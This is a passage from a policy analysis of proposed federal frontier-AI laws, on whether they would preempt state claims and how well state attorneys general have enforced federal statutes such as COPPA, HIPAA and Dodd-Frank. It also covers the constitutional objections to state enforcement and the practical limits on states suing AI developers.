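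The state could bring that allegation under more than one law, and whether the claim survives would depend on which law it used. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, or one for negligence, should survive under either proposal because it rests on general law. GAAIA would probably preempt a claim that OpenAI had ignored the risk framework it published under SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, that claim would survive only if courts accepted the argument about matching state laws. Otherwise, California would have to opt in and sue to enforce the federal framework duty, and the Justice Department could then pause the state's case by filing its own.

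The FRONTIER Act is slightly less clear than GAAIA about negligence and product liability claims, because it does not mention the common law. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices also covered duties imposed by common-law suits, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same word. A developer could therefore argue that a suit over its failure to warn of a catastrophic risk imposes a new duty to disclose. The exemption for general requirements should defeat that argument, but restoring GAAIA's sentence on common-law remedies would remove the doubt.

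### Why children's laws got their own exemption

Attorneys general and Congress have also disagreed over preempting state laws on children's online safety. In 2026, attorneys general opposed the federal KIDS Act because it would have overridden state protections stronger than its own. Bullock had a similar objection to GAAIA, and thought it made no political sense to risk popular child safety laws in exchange for a bill that contained no child safety rules.

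The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that fight by expressly preserving state laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls. The Act's exemption for deployment rules excludes duties that affect how a developer trains or tests a model, but its exemption for laws protecting minors does not. A state could therefore require companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm in children. If a state imposed the same requirement for adult users, this exemption would not apply, and the state would have to show that the requirement fell outside the three areas covered by the ban.

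## How well state enforcement of federal law has worked

State attorneys general have been able to enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) since 2000. Few did so in the first two decades, but in August 2026 a case that combined COPPA and state consumer protection claims led to a settlement with Meta worth up to $17 billion. Their record under COPPA and similar statutes suggests that they would seldom enforce a federal standard against AI developers, and would usually do so alongside their own states' laws.

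### COPPA cases from 2007 to 2026

Texas brought the first state COPPA cases in December 2007, against the companies behind Gamesradar.com and TheDollPalace.com. Neither company was based in Texas, according to Proskauer's *Texas Attorney General Settles One of First State COPPA Enforcement Actions* (2008). Other states preferred to use their own statutes. New York had settled with Facebook that October under its consumer protection laws, according to Goodwin's *FTC No Longer the Lone COPPA Watchdog as States Bring Enforcement Actions* (2009). New Jersey settled a COPPA suit against an app developer in 2012, but most states still left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, as Inside Privacy's *New Jersey AG Settles COPPA Suit with Mobile App Developer* noted at the time.

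States often recovered small sums. Keller and Heckman's *Another State AG Weighs in on Children's Privacy* reports that Texas sued the app maker Juxta Labs under state law and obtained $30,000 and a promise to comply with COPPA. New York recovered more in 2018, when Oath, formerly AOL, paid $4.95 million over advertising on children's websites.

In 2019 New York joined the Federal Trade Commission in accusing Google and its subsidiary YouTube of violating COPPA by tracking viewers of children's channels without parental consent. Google settled for $170 million, of which $136 million went to the commission and $34 million to New York. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, thought the penalty was too low.

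New Mexico had sued without federal help the year before. It accused Tiny Lab Productions, a maker of children's games, and several advertising companies of collecting children's data through the games, and added state consumer protection and privacy claims. In 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claims against most of the advertising companies because New Mexico had not adequately alleged that they knew the games were meant for children. The case against Google continued until 2021, when Google settled it and a separate suit over student data for a few million dollars.

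California also combined federal and state claims in 2024 against the game company Tilting Point Media, which paid $500,000 to settle alleged breaches of COPPA and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The company had allegedly shared data from children playing a SpongeBob game, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mobile Game App Settles with California AG in Privacy Case* (2024).

In April 2025, Michigan sued Roku, a streaming company, alleging that it collected children's personal information without proper notice or consent and let others collect it (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Lawsuit Against Roku for Allegedly Violating Children’s Data Privacy*, 2025). The state had combined its COPPA claims with others, and the court dismissed all but the COPPA claims (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Michigan Federal Court Narrows Roku Privacy Suit to COPPA Claims*). Florida sued Roku over children's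 data under state law and had a settlement by June 2026. Waagmeester (2026), in *Roku and state resolve complaint alleging the sale of children’s data*, describes the settlement as bringing the company into compliance with that law. Roku agreed to spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and child privacy (Law360, *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit*).

In a much larger case, thirty-three states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram and had collected the data of children under 13 in breach of COPPA. In June 2026 the judge agreed that Meta had not obtained parental consent in the way COPPA requires, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Trial opened on August 18 and the parties settled eight days later. The *Joint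 Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) resolves the federal and state claims together, so it is impossible to tell how much Meta paid to settle the COPPA claims. Meta denied wrongdoing.

Fifty-one attorneys general joined the $17 billion settlement with Meta, which also limits teenagers' time on the company's apps (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The payments are spread over ten years, and some are due only if rival platforms accept comparable terms.

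### Health privacy and consumer finance

Congress gave attorneys general power to enforce the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, in 2009. Two years later, only two had used it, despite training from federal agencies. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2011), in *State attorneys general not leaping to embrace HIPAA enforcement*, quotes Kimberly Leonard's reporting that the likely reasons included tight state budgets and a preference for suing under state privacy laws. The first multistate HIPAA suit did not come until December 2018. It ended with a medical records company paying 16 states $900,000.

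The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let states enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by financial companies. Chopra and Frotman (2025) count about fifty state actions under that power, with every state taking part in at least one. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau filed about 350 cases between 2011 and January 2024, roughly seven for each state action. Chopra and Frotman call the arrangement a success, but Chopra used to direct the bureau and Frotman was its general counsel.

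HIPAA and Dodd-Frank mostly leave stricter state laws in place, so attorneys general could act under state law instead of enforcing the federal statutes, and many did. The FRONTIER Act would often remove that option, which might lead to more federal-law cases than the older statutes produced.

### What the case counts leave out

The main empirical study is Widman and Cox's *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority* (2011), which examined state cases under sixteen federal consumer protection laws. Widman and Cox sorted the cases by date, whether one state or several had sued, and whether a federal agency was involved. They found "measured use" of the powers and strong cooperation between state and federal officials, which counts against the fear that attorneys general would flood the courts. But the study predates the Meta case and almost all state enforcement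 of Dodd-Frank.

Totals also depend heavily on how researchers count joint cases. *State Attorneys General & Privacy* (2025), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), catalogued over 220 state privacy cases and settlements from 2020 to 2024. The Record's *State attorneys general stepping up privacy enforcement, watchdog finds* reported more than 1,200 from the same research. The lower total most likely includes each joint action once, while the higher one includes it once for each state. When 40 attorneys general settle with one company, they sign 40 separate agreements, according to their national association, NAAG.

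Enforcement also varies widely between states. A 2019 study by Mattera and Baggaley, excerpted in an Open Casebook chapter, compiled more than 7,600 state cases of all kinds since 2000. Massachusetts accounted for 1,765 and New York for 1,128. If AI cases followed that pattern, a few large offices would bring most of them, and enforcement would depend heavily on whether those offices opted in.

Lawsuit counts cannot measure how many violations went unpunished, how many companies behaved better because a state might sue, or how much influence a single case had. Lemos (2011), in *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, argues that enforcement is a distinct form of state power. A state can decide how aggressively to enforce a federal statute and argue for its own reading of it, even where Congress has barred it from writing its own rules.

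### Do states act when federal agencies don't?

Supporters of concurrent enforcement expect states to step in when an industry has captured its federal regulator. Critics expect extra cost, distorted policy and unclear accountability. In *State Enforcement of National Policy*, Rose thinks both sides are right and that the balance of benefits and harms depends on the field.

Some cases clearly support the argument for state enforcement. The states took Meta to trial over COPPA without the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2026, after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had cut back its enforcement, Virginia's Republican attorney general sued companies that financed home solar panels, alleging $200 million in money-losing loans. JD Supra's *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance* observes that the suit closely followed a blueprint from Chopra, a Democratic appointee.

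The broader evidence is less encouraging. *State-Level Antitrust Enforcement*, a statistical study of state cases, found that states were more likely to sue when federal antitrust activity was higher, which suggests that they were not mainly filling gaps in federal enforcement. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman 2019) similarly argues that enforcers often follow one another to the same defendants instead of pursuing new ones. Following may sometimes help, since a federal investigation can uncover evidence that a state could not afford to find. But a state office that depends on federal investigations is a weak backup when those investigations stop.

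Federal enforcement of COPPA also continued. TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million to settle a Justice Department case, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. A month later, a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier federal consent decree against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). So judges can sometimes block a federal settlement that concedes too much.

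### Conflicting readings and political suits

Texas's first settlement under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) showed that state and federal enforcers can apply the same law differently. COPPA is not a general safety law, but Texas made TheDollPalace.com accept limits on content. The law firm Proskauer noted that these limits had no precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's COPPA settlements.

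The Meta deal raises the same problem in reverse. The 51 attorneys general gave up COPPA claims over children's data that Meta keeps solely to improve its detection of users under 13. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, that release doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission, or Texas, which settled separately for at least $1.05 billion. Meta could therefore follow the states' agreement and still face a federal COPPA case over the same data.

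An AI developer could face similar conflicts over when it had enough information to start the 72-hour reporting clock. It would probably adopt the strictest reading for the whole country, since running a separate reporting process for each state would make little sense. Judges would settle some of the disagreements, and the Justice Department could join a state's case to argue for the federal view, but it is unclear how much weight a court should give each side. Gluck (2014) found that lower courts had split on questions about deference and enforcement in statutes that rely on states, and that the Supreme Court had not resolved those questions.

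The fear of politically motivated suits also has some basis. After Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that advertisements on X were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the group under state consumer law. A federal court blocked the investigation in 2024 because it was probably retaliation for protected speech, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2025. The antitrust study also found that large states with Democratic attorneys general were more likely to sue.

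Big technology cases have often crossed party lines, though. Colorado's Democratic attorney general and Kentucky's Republican one helped lead the Meta case. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 were Republicans, and they did so during a Republican administration. Political misuse is more likely when one attorney general acts alone, and the FRONTIER Act would let one sue without partners or federal consent. But the same official can already bring a political case under state consumer law, where the standards are vaguer than a 72-hour deadline.

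### Could state offices judge frontier AI safety?

State attorneys general are already taking action on AI. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Attorney General Enforcement* (2026) counts 12 state AI actions in the part of 2026 it covers. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the October suits against OpenAI were filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages. One objection in the suits is that the company sped up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). States are thus litigating over how a frontier developer tests its products, with or without a federal statute.

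Enforcing much of the FRONTIER Act would take less technical skill than that. A state would need only documents and competent lawyers to prove that a company missed a deadline, denied an auditor access or skipped a test it had promised to run. But it would need AI specialists to prove that a company's defences against model theft were too weak. An IVO's report would give the state a starting point for such a case, but the developer would hire its own experts to dispute it, and the state might have only the redacted version.

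States can pool money and staff or hire help. In the Roku case, Michigan worked with a private plaintiffs' firm, Korein Tillery, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Michigan Attorney General Takes Action Against Roku, Alleging COPPA Violations*. The Meta negotiations lasted more than two years and involved technical experts on all sides. The resulting settlement gave the states an independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices, so the other offices don't each need their own specialists.

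A similar committee for frontier AI could hire a few engineers and read IVO reports for every state that had opted in. The FRONTIER Act does not create or fund one. Experience with HIPAA suggests that training and legal authority are not enough if an attorney general's office cannot afford to bring a case.

### Two constitutional objections

A developer could argue that state suits for federal penalties violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President the executive power and the duty to see that federal law is carried out. In *Printz*, Scalia objected that the Brady Act gave federal duties to thousands of local officers whom the President could not control. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that only officers of the United States may sue to enforce a federal statute on the public's behalf. A federal judge in Florida used similar reasoning in 2024 to dismiss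 a whistleblower's suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government.

In *Taking Care of Federal Law* (2015), Litman replies that Article II does not require that only the President vindicate the public's interest in enforcing federal statutes. Unlike the sheriffs in *Printz*, an attorney general who opts in uses the state's own power to sue and is not under federal orders. Congress's practice also favours the states, as it has passed so many provisions for state enforcement that Thomas Andrews of the Ohio Attorney General's office compiled them in a reference work, *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes* (2024).

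The FRONTIER Act's automatic stay has faults as policy, but it helps here because it leaves the President more control over state cases than COPPA does. Adding a diligence test would reduce that control slightly, but courts have heard private suits under the Clean Water Act's diligence test for decades.

The objection under Article III is more serious. Article III requires anyone suing in federal court to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot satisfy the injury requirement simply by authorizing the suit.

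Michigan lost most of its case against Roku for lack of standing. Judge Stephen Murphy ruled that only residents, not the state, could sue over the disclosure of their viewing histories, according to MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Michigan's Video Privacy Claims Against Roku*. He let the COPPA claims proceed, noting that the statute authorizes attorneys general to sue. But the ruling is weak support for the FRONTIER Act. Roku had not asked him to dismiss the COPPA claims, as Regulatory Oversight's *Streaming Under Scrutiny* (2025) explains, and COPPA has states sue on behalf of affected residents, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

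The closest precedent is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), in which an environmental group sued a Chicago manufacturer that had filed its toxic chemical reports years late. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, because the company had filed the reports before the suit began and any penalty would go to the US Treasury. A developer that reported a theft 30 days late could make the same argument against a state.

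The state would have a stronger argument for standing than the environmental group had in *Steel Co.* It has hospitals and power systems to protect, and it could show that an earlier warning would have helped it prepare. It also has an interest in its residents' safety that a private group lacks. Congress could strengthen the state's position by letting it keep the penalty, since the Court suggested in *Steel Co.* that money payable to the plaintiff might count as a remedy. Congress could also let states sue in state court, where Article III does not apply.

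### Where AI differs from children's privacy

COPPA covers far more websites and apps than the Federal Trade Commission could ever sue, so states can help by finding offenders the commission missed. But only a handful of companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and federal officials would know them all, so states would add little coverage. They would mainly help by suing when federal officials knew of a violation and chose not to act.

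Violations of an AI standard would also be harder for outsiders to detect. New Mexico was able to draw on university researchers who had run children's apps and recorded what data they sent. No outsider can run a similar test to find out whether a developer has concealed a theft of model weights, so a state would depend on the company's own reports, its auditors or a leak.

In children's privacy cases, an attorney general can point to local victims and win money for the state. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from Meta. But if someone stole the weights of a frontier model and used them to help make a biological weapon, people in Ohio and Oregon might be in equal danger. If Ohio sued, it would bear the whole cost of a lawsuit that protected everyone, so its attorney general might reasonably hope that another state would sue instead. Unless states can keep the penalties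 or share the costs, AI suits could be even rarer than COPPA suits have been.

Delay would also matter more. The Meta case took almost three years, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models. Attorneys general can move faster when they face a fixed date. In November 2026, a bipartisan group of 42 challenged Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million accounts, filing eight days before the auction was due, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The auction date was public, but a state might learn of a dangerous model only after its release.
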